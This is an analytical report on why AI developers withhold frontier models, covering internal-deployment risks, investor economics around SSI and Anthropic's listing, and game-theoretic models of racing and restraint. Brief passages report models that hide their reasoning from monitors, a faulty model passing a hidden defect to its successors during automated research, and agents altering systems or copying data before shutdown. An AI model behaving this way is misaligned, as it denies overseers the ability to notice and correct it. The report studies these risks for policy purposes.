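METR observes that stopping the use of a model ends the risks from using it, but not the risk of theft. A thief needs only to find a place where the developer stores the weights, so somebody has to guard them for as long as they exist.

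Withholding a model makes some kinds of copying harder. Rivals can't see the model's answers, so they can't train an imitation on them. The developer can also keep the weights on fewer machines if it has no customers to serve. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection. A developer loses that protection when it announces that it has a model too dangerous to sell, because thieves then know that the model exists and is worth stealing.

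A stolen internal model may be more dangerous than the version on sale. Developers often keep "helpful-only" variants that lack the public models' safety filters, so someone who stole one would have no filters to remove.

Employees can use these variants without stealing anything. METR warns that staff could misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and a release test doesn't address that risk if internal use has already begun. Few people are involved, but they know the company's systems well and may be the ones responsible for watching for misuse.

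### Faster research inside the company

A withheld model can help build its successor. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using ratings from its own models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

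Leading a quarter of the work does not make research a quarter faster. As a rough illustration, suppose AI did its share instantly and the rest took people as long as before. If the share is s, research would run 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Real research doesn't follow this formula closely, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, and experiments still need time on scarce chips no matter how quickly someone designs them. But the table does show that most of the acceleration comes when people have little of the work left to do, which is why the trend matters more than the current figure.

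*AI Behind Closed Doors* gives an example in which progress rises from a threefold to a ninefold gain each year. It describes this as a tripling, but the speed of progress only doubles, because the gains multiply (9 = 3 × 3) and the company would make two years of progress in one. The same delay in release would then leave the public further behind. Six months of further work would put the company's internal models about 1.7 times ahead of the public's at the slower pace and three times ahead at the faster pace.

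Apollo's main concern about using models for AI research is that people could lose control of that research. If a model with a hidden fault helps to design, train and test the next one, it may pass the fault on, and staff may have less time to check each step as the work speeds up. Withholding the model from customers would not stop this process and might speed it up, since the developer could use its chips for research instead of running the model for customers.

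### Capability that outsiders don't know about

A company with much better AI than anyone else could gain an advantage in business, politics or security before others realised they needed to respond. *AI Behind Closed Doors* treats this undetected concentration of power as its other main danger. METR argues that the public has a right to know about very powerful models so that people can prepare or object. Its example is an image generator that produces photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know such a tool exists may believe suspicious pictures that they might otherwise distrust.

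The mathematical results are a mild example of how much a company controls what outsiders learn. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. The public learned of it on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. AFP's *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge acknowledged people might view the timing cynically. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, concerning the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

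However, secrecy and withholding are separate choices. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview on the day it announced it would not sell the model generally. A developer can also sell one model openly while saying nothing about a stronger one. For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internal deployment by the work a model does, such as research or safety testing, and includes models that are also on sale. It argues that policymakers and the public still lack the information to measure the risks, although California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

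### The case for keeping a model inside

Restricting a model to staff greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse it. If one person in a million would use it for a serious attack, there would be about 100 such people among 100 million customers, but an expected 0.005 among 5,000 employees. These figures are invented for illustration. An employee with an unfiltered model could do more harm than a typical customer, but would have to do 20,000 times as much to cancel out the difference.

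Internal use is also easier to monitor than public use. A developer can log what its staff do with a model, limit what the model can reach, and have people approve risky actions. Applying these measures to millions of customers would be hard, and many of those customers have a reasonable claim to privacy. METR accepts that tests before release prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers, and that a developer can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use.

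Monitoring works only if the records are accurate and somebody reads them. Mills's sources described models that hide their reasoning, and if they are right, the developer is losing one of its best ways to notice a problem. Even a quick shutdown can happen only after the developer notices one, and by then an agent may already have changed another system or copied data elsewhere.

A developer can also stop a model at once after releasing it as a product that runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic did this in June, when it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Being able to stop a model is therefore a clear advantage of internal use over open weights, but a much smaller one over such a product.

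The argument that internal use is safer than release is strongest for models whose main danger is misuse by customers, such as for advanced cyberattacks. It is much weaker for a model that may act against its developer's instructions, because staff would give it some of the most sensitive work in the company.

### What each option would change

The choices that Mills's sources described affect different risks. The entries below are judgements, based on the arguments above.

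| Risk | Keep the model internal | Sell only narrower products | Stop training new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Removes it for that model | Reduces it, if the limits hold | Leaves it for models already on sale |
| Accidents in training and testing | Leaves it, and may increase it if staff rely on the model more | Leaves it | Ends accidents in new training, but not in the use of existing models |
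| Misuse by staff | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it for existing models |
| Theft of the weights | Mostly leaves it | Mostly leaves it | Leaves existing weights to guard, but adds no new ones |
| Faster research by the developer | Leaves it, and may increase it by freeing chips | Leaves it | Greatly reduces it |
| Capability hidden from the public | May increase it, unless the developer publishes what the model can do | Reduces it in the areas where it sells products | Stops the gap from growing |

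Narrower products would let scientists and businesses benefit from a model without giving every customer its full abilities. The public would also see some of what the company has developed. But a product for mathematicians may use the same weights as a model that can plan a cyberattack. Its safety would then depend on the limits placed around the model, much as Fable 5's depends on its filters.

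Stopping training addresses the most routes to harm, though a developer would still have to guard and supervise its existing models. It could go further and delete the weights of a model it considered too dangerous. That would end the risk of theft if no other copy existed, but the developer's researchers could no longer study what made the model unsafe.

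## What does holding back cost, and why do investors accept it?

A model that stays inside the company can speed up its research, but no customer pays for it, and the company still has to pay for chips and salaries. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has pledged to sell nothing before its first safe superintelligence, so it needs patient investors to cover these costs. Anthropic relies mainly on customers, and most of its revenue comes from its newest models, so it loses sales when it holds one back.

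By a rough calculation, a three-month delay in late 2026 would have cost Anthropic a few billion dollars, and it had many times that amount in cash. But a developer that fell behind its rivals for a year could lose far more. There is very little evidence on how investors would respond.

### A company with no revenue

SSI raised $1 billion in 2024, the year Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders started it. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025 and that it had raised over $3 billion before the chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* gives lower figures, about $2 billion raised and a valuation of roughly $30 billion. Its total may leave out the first $1 billion.

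Nvidia and SSI called Nvidia's investment "substantial", but nobody has officially confirmed the amount. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. TechNews' *傳輝達砸 50 億美元，投資 OpenAI 共同創辦人新創公司* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion, citing an unnamed Reuters source, and The Insider puts it at "several billion", citing another unnamed source. If $5 billion is right, SSI has raised more than $8 billion in about two years, an amount Anthropic received from its customers in about six weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

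Other companies have also raised money without products. *The Economist* counted 29 research-first laboratories, most of them without a commercial product, which had raised $23 billion in total. That averages about $0.8 billion each, roughly a tenth of SSI's apparent total.

### What SSI's investors get for their money

An investor in SSI can lose at most what they put in, and would own part of an enormously valuable company if it succeeded. The stake is therefore like an option, a contract that costs a limited amount and pays off only if things go well.

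Suppose that success would make SSI worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it listed on the stock market, and that failure would leave it worth nothing. At a valuation of $32 billion, an investor would break even if the chance of success were 32/1,500, or about 2%. This is too generous, since SSI will probably sell more shares to pay for research and investors expect a return for waiting. If later share sales halve the investor's portion, and the investor wants 20% a year for five years, the chance has to be about 11%:

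**32/1,500 × 2 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.11**

An investor who believes Sutskever has at least a one-in-nine chance could reasonably buy. But the required chance rises with each year of waiting. On these assumptions it passes 100% after about 17 years, so even certain success wouldn't give the investor the return they wanted. Sutskever guessed in 2025 that the kind of AI he wants to build was five to 20 years away. The pledge therefore costs investors fairly little if the AI arrives near the early end of that range. Near the late end, they would miss their return even if he succeeded, unless success is worth much more than $1.5 trillion.

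Investors are also paying for Sutskever himself. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) notes that SSI had given no public demonstration in two years and attributes its valuation to his reputation as OpenAI's former chief scientist. Relying on reputation makes sense when there is no product to assess, but a reputation earned at OpenAI is weak evidence about a new method that almost nobody outside SSI has seen. Nvidia saw some of SSI's research before investing, so later investors may treat its decision as a favourable sign, although Nvidia had reasons to invest that they don't share.

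One of those reasons is that Nvidia sells chips. SSI had relied mainly on Google's, and The Decoder points out that the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google as a supplier. SSI may also spend some of Nvidia's money on Nvidia hardware. If it spent $4 billion of the $5 billion that way and Nvidia made $2 billion in gross profit on the sale, the stake would in effect have cost Nvidia $3 billion. Nvidia would make that profit whether or not SSI ever released anything. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is also an investor in SSI, according to Exame, and has supplied it with computing power.

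Financial investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital don't sell chips, so they depend more on a successful product or a higher valuation. Globes reported in August that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, which is unconfirmed but plausible. Investors who agreed to the pledge in 2024 can't easily get their money back, but they can refuse to provide more. A company with no customers would then have to find other investors, cut its research or sell something.

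### A company that lives on new models

Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. According to Financial Express, an amended version gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

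New models bring in most of this money. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80% of "last quarter's" revenue. The quarter, which the article doesn't name, is probably July to September, because the article came out in late October and discusses third-quarter growth. It could also be April to June, the last quarter with full accounts in the first public version of the prospectus.

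Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote an earlier draft in which Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Anthropic had kept to that cadence in September, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace itself.

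Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Financial Express gives its total commitments as $895.4 billion at the end of September, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counted contracts worth up to $807 billion in the first public version. Yeni Şafak says Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion, and that the total could nearly double if planned or cancellable contracts are included. For instance, Anthropic can leave a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036.

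These contracts make a delay more expensive. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If customers use Claude less because a rival has a better model, Anthropic's revenue falls but those fixed costs don't. The prospectus warns that slower-than-expected growth could increase the risk of default under the company's financing agreements.

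Anthropic warned investors that safety could cost them money. Yeni Şafak reports that the company acknowledged its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with looser rules. Anthropic also said that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns.

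Investors had less indication of how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but didn't disclose what it spends, beyond an earlier statement that safety took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. thezvi, who read the whole prospectus, thinks Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to look more like a normal company.

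### What a three-month delay might cost

If new models bring in 80% of the third quarter's $16.96 billion, about $13.6 billion a quarter depends on having recent models to sell. If Anthropic delayed its next model by three months and a fifth of that business went to rivals, it would lose about $2.7 billion, by this rough estimate.

The fifth is an invented figure, so the table shows the results for other figures. The last column assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have repeated its third-quarter operating loss, and that none of its costs would fall when customers left.

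| Share of new-model sales lost to rivals | Revenue lost | Operating loss for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 20% | $2.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 50% | $6.8 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 100% | $13.6 billion | $14.1 billion |

The $13.6 billion is an upper bound on the sales at risk in a quarter of that size. Delaying the next model would leave the current ones on the market, and most customers would presumably keep using them for a few months. The cost to Anthropic may also be lower because the sales it reports through cloud marketplaces include the share that the cloud companies keep (Collins 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

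But the calculation leaves out growth. If revenue rose by another 45% in the next quarter, 80% of that quarter's revenue would be nearly $20 billion. The calculation also assumes that customers return as soon as the new model comes out. A business that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model may stay with the rival for years. Five customers provide a quarter of the revenue, so losing even a few of them could matter a great deal.

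Anthropic could afford a one-time loss of any size shown in the table. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November share sale, including private sales to other companies, raised over $107 billion more, though a small part went to the founders. Repeated delays would be harder to absorb because Anthropic's spending plans are based on revenue continuing to grow quickly.

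Anthropic's 2026 revenue suggests that holding back its best model need not hurt sales much. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview for most of the second quarter, but revenue that quarter was still 145% higher than in the first because it had other models to sell. In the third quarter, with Fable 5 on general sale throughout, growth slowed to about 45%. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra.

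Nobody can say how fast Anthropic would have grown in the spring if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone. But its growth seems to have depended more on what customers could buy and what rivals offered than on whether it was holding back a better model. A delay probably costs a developer little revenue if it already sells a good model, but a lot if it is trying to catch up.

### What the developer gets back

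A company can still benefit from using a withheld model internally. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic estimated what its own use of Claude would have cost at customer prices. In April 2026 the monthly figure passed what the company spent on staff, not counting pay in shares. By September it was more than 250 times January's figure. The estimate exaggerates the benefit, because the company would probably use Claude less if it had to pay those prices. It also covers all of Anthropic's models, not only unreleased ones. But it shows why a developer might keep running a model it had decided not to sell.

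Holding back may also prevent a much larger loss. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if it discovers dangerous abilities after release. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

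If an accident would cost Anthropic $100 billion and a delay would cost it $2.7 billion, the delay pays for itself if it reduces the chance of an accident by at least 2.7 percentage points. Shareholders who care only about money would therefore support some delays, but fewer than would be best for the public, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm its model does. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

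### Who could force a delay, or prevent one

Shareholders usually elect a company's directors and can replace them if profits suffer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the main features of the company's structure, which weakens that threat.

| Feature | What it permits | What it doesn't compel |
|---|---|---|
| Public-benefit status | Directors must balance shareholders' money against the people the company affects and its public purpose, so they can give up profit for safety | Any particular balance. Directors could cite the same duty to defend a release |
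| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the board | A vote by the trustees on whether to release a model |
| Founders' share | The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so other shareholders can't outvote them | A decision by the founders to put safety first |
| Non-voting shares | Business partners can invest without getting a say in elections | Any limit on their influence as suppliers and resellers |

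The founders can thus hold a model back or release it without losing a shareholder vote. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that they owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the price of the share sale, so a 10% fall in the shares would have cost them about $15 billion.

The Trust could in principle replace directors who released dangerous models, but it is doubtful that it can act against the founders' wishes. The blog AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, on the day Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the Trust. thezvi writes that, under the structure in the prospectus, the founders can use another special class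 of shares to overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. He expects the Trust to gain control only when enough founders have left, and thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

The Trust's record doesn't settle the question. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes an announcement of 14 April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board. Anthropic had announced a week earlier that it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale, so its best-known case of holding back came before the Trust had chosen most of the directors. There is also no public sign that the trustees asked for it.

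*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a July 2026 essay, considers who could make a publicly listed Anthropic stop before its next training run. It rules out the company's own safety policy, its customers, its computing suppliers and its public shareholders. That leaves the Trust, and the essay says the prospectus would show whether it had the power to do so. If thezvi's reading is right, the Trust is better able to protect founders who want to hold back than to restrain those who don't.

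Such structures can also change. OpenAI has a non-profit foundation above its business. If that structure lowered the company's price in a share sale, a critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask state attorneys general to loosen its agreement with them.

### How investors have reacted so far

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that some investors might pay less for a company that can put its mission before profit. Any discount was too small to spoil the listing. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold the shares at $83 on 18 November, and they closed at $97.17 the next day, their first day of trading. Investors paid these prices even though the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October.

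Demand for Anthropic's shares could be strong even if buyers didn't approve of holding models back. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that funds that copy a stock index would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Their managers don't assess Anthropic's safety policy before buying. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies took part in the private sale, and several of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic. The analyst Lukas Muehlbauer thought some buyers just didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

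The valuations before the listing are also hard to interpret. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion when it withheld Mythos Preview in April, and thought the decision could pay off in the long run. Anthropic later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Withholding the model may have helped by advertising how strong it was, but revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which would have raised the valuation anyway.

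Anthropic's valuation fell in the autumn because of slower growth and a nervous market, not a delayed model. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The total drop of several hundred billion dollars was many times the estimated cost of a three-month delay.

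OpenAI's investors also seem to have tolerated delays. The company held back GPT-6 Astra for 27 days in the summer and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. By November it was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had told investors that growth accelerated after Astra's launch. The valuation was only OpenAI's target, and the company was already selling a popular model when it cancelled the release, which would have made the cancellation easier for investors to accept.

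Google's delay to Gemini 4 Argon is a poor test of how investors react when a company holds back a model. Its parent company, Alphabet, also earns money from advertising and cloud computing, so a two-week wait for one model would barely affect its share price. Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from AI, so its shares should react more clearly to a delay.

Soon after Anthropic listed on the stock market, it announced that Amodei had postponed pretraining for a new model. But the delay was to training, so it would affect sales only months later, and OpenAI's leaders published their essay on limiting superintelligence the same day.

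An analyst could separate the effect of a delay from other news by comparing Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over the same days. If Anthropic's shares fell 5% while the others fell 3%, the delay could explain at most about two percentage points of the fall, unless good news about Anthropic had hidden part of its effect. At the $1.3 trillion that Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, two points would be $26 billion, nearly ten times the $2.7 billion in lost sales estimated above. A fall that large would suggest that investors feared a lasting loss of customers to rivals.

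## How do rivals respond when one developer holds back?

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to its rivals, and how much it loses depends largely on what those rivals do. In 2026 OpenAI and Google gave selected defenders early access to strong models, much as Anthropic had, but they also kept releasing stronger ones. Several company leaders said they would welcome a slower pace for the whole industry, but so far most of the slowing has come from companies acting alone or from government intervention.

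### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each finished a risky model, and each must decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one company's payoff in each case, using invented numbers. The last row assumes that releasing lowers a company's payoff by 3.5, perhaps through lawsuits or lost trust.

| This company's choice | If the other holds back | If the other releases |
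|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 7 | 2 |
| Release, with no penalty | 10 | 6 |
| Release, with a penalty of 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Without the penalty, each company does better by releasing its model, whatever the other does, because it gets 10 instead of 7 if the other holds back and 6 instead of 2 if the other releases. Both therefore release and get 6, although each would have got 7 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

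With the penalty, a company does better by holding back if its rival holds back (7 against 6.5) and by releasing if its rival releases (2.5 against 2). It is now stable for both to hold back or for both to release, since neither company gains by changing its choice alone. The problem has become one of assurance, in which each company is willing to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 7p + 2(1 − p) and releasing is worth 6.5p + 2.5(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 50%.

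A slightly larger penalty makes restraint much easier. At a penalty of 3.8, a company needs to be only 20% confident that its rival will hold back, and above 4 it holds back regardless. Below 3, the companies face the prisoner's dilemma again. Commey describes a private developer as weighing its profit against the share of the harm it has to bear. If a release did 35 units of harm and the developer bore a tenth of it, the penalty would be 3.5.

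The result changes if an accident would hurt both companies equally, whichever of them caused it. A company that expects its rival to release will then suffer the harm anyway, so it gains 4 by releasing too, however large the harm is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which the winner gets a sizeable advantage, and finds that players deploy as early as they would if there were no risk of a shared catastrophe. In the two-company game, by contrast, a shared harm above 3 makes joint restraint stable as well as joint release. Even so, shared harm deters release less than a penalty that falls on whoever releases.

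Companies can change these payoffs to some extent. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely:

- the companies trust each other to cooperate
- they gain a lot if both do
- a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't
- it gains little by exploiting a rival's restraint
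- both lose heavily if neither cooperates.

The last four correspond to the 7, the 2, the 10 and the 6 in the table. Liability lowers the 10 and the 6. A company that already sells a good model can fall back on it and get more than 2, which may be why Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview with so little apparent loss.

Real companies also compete repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and retaliate against a rival that abandons it. Askell and colleagues expect this to make cooperation easier than a single-round game suggests. They also warn that companies have more to gain by defecting when they are close together in a race, as the leading American developers are.

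### What rivals know about each other's progress

Withholding a model partly hides it from competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that hiding progress can make a race safer. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

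The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When all teams know each other's capability, the leader knows how close the second team is and cuts safety just enough to make chasing it pointless. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. The second row shows an exception to the general pattern, in which full information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. This happens when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with taking risks. In both rows, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but extra competitors can undo this benefit. With five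 teams instead of two, the risk in the first row rises from 0% to 60%.

On this account, publishing detailed test results for Mythos Preview, as Anthropic did, could have been dangerous, because the results showed other developers how far behind they were and might have shown a leading developer that a rival was close. A developer that withheld a model secretly would have avoided this.

However, Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, and find that restraint is harder when companies can hide their AI models. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate g, on a scale where a company's top speed of AI development is 1. If either company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a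 risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can settle into developing AI only as fast as safety research allows, because each knows that if it goes faster, the other will start racing too.

If companies keep new models hidden for a time L, a company that cheats gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If safety research moved at half of full speed, a cheat would gain a 21-day lead in that time. If Anthropic had said nothing until Fable 5 went on sale, 105 days after that first internal use, the lead would have been about 52 days.

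Secrecy matters most at intermediate levels of risk. If the danger is low enough, companies race no matter how open they are, and if it is high enough, they can sustain a slower pace even when models stay hidden for a long time. In one example at intermediate risk, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, but that is enough to make it race.

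Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become self-sustaining. But quick detection tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first. When the companies trust each other only moderately, improving monitoring can therefore undermine an early stop at first, and support one only once the monitoring is good enough.

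These results differ mainly because the papers assume different things about what companies can do with the information. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close, but it also has a reason to keep its word if it learns that the rival has done so. It would therefore make sense for companies that want to slow down together to reveal whether they are training a new model, perhaps through evaluators embedded in each company, while saying less about how good it is. In practice, it may be difficult to reveal one without the other.

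All three papers are also about how fast companies develop AI, so a company that withheld one model but trained the next at full speed would not count as having slowed down.

### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company was wary of speeding up progress by demonstrating what AI could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a widely reported estimate put it at 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and said that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller by then.

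Delaying Claude's release gave Anthropic more time to study it privately. The delay may also have postponed the public race between chatbots, but probably not by much. If Claude was ready to launch in June 2022 and would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT later did, the delay postponed the race by about six months. Anthropic could not prevent the race, because OpenAI was free to launch its own chatbot.

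Anthropic lost the chance to be first to reach the public, and ChatGPT became the chatbot most people had heard of. But the loss doesn't seem to have been permanent. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that later entrants to a market often do better than the first, because they can learn from the first entrant's mistakes and copy its research.

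Secrecy may have weakened whatever effect Anthropic's delay had on OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic helped to persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch ChatGPT quickly. If so, OpenAI knew it had a competitor but had no public promise from Anthropic to hold back, so Anthropic's restraint couldn't reassure it.

### After Mythos Preview

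In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was holding back Mythos Preview and explained why. Within days, reporters wrote that OpenAI was planning a limited release of its own. OpenAI also put the similarly capable GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have built GPT-5.5 in response, since training a model takes much longer than 16 days. A company can change its access rules more quickly, so Anthropic's example may well have influenced OpenAI's. But OpenAI had vetted customers for GPT-3 years earlier, so it did not need to borrow the idea. By the autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had programmes that gave selected defenders better cybersecurity tools than the public had. The White House prompted some of the restraint in the meantime by asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

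The companies thus imitated the limited preview while continuing to match each other's capabilities. They gave up little by copying the preview, because the voluntary restrictions on Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon lasted between about two and nine weeks, and each company had other models to sell meanwhile. They would have to give up far more to copy a slowdown in development.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes that good practices spread partly through recruitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practices. Restraint could plausibly spread this way without any agreement, even if rivals care only about hiring. thezvi objects that Anthropic also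 encourages others to race by racing itself, and that it could set the same example from second place.

Developers that publish open weights have less use for a limited preview, because they can't control access after publication. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot continued to release strong open-weight models in 2026, and there is no public sign that either delayed one because of Anthropic's example. They may benefit when an American company holds back. Axios reported in June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, that Chinese models had taken several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service through which customers use many companies' models. But it linked the models' growing use to customers' cost-cutting, which would have drawn people to cheap models anyway.

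Google's behaviour in the autumn is harder to classify. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon. The article, published on a partisan site, also claims that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay on 30 November, after all four Google releases, so Google was not exploiting that delay.

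In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fast development by a company that is behind doesn't necessarily mean that restraint has failed. In their cooperative solution, the leader waits while the follower develops at full speed, and the two slow down together only once they are level. Google had been trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its releases are as consistent with that pattern as with an ordinary race. Its behavior after it catches up will be better evidence of which is happening.

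### Attempts to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Both men were describing the assurance problem in the two-company game. Their answers are weak evidence that the companies are in that game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to stop.

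The next public attempt came in July, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh report that it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown.

In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He had come to this view over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all voiced support, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put new models on sale within the next ten weeks. None of them had promised to stop releasing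 models, so they broke no pledge, but the releases show that a general endorsement commits a company to little.

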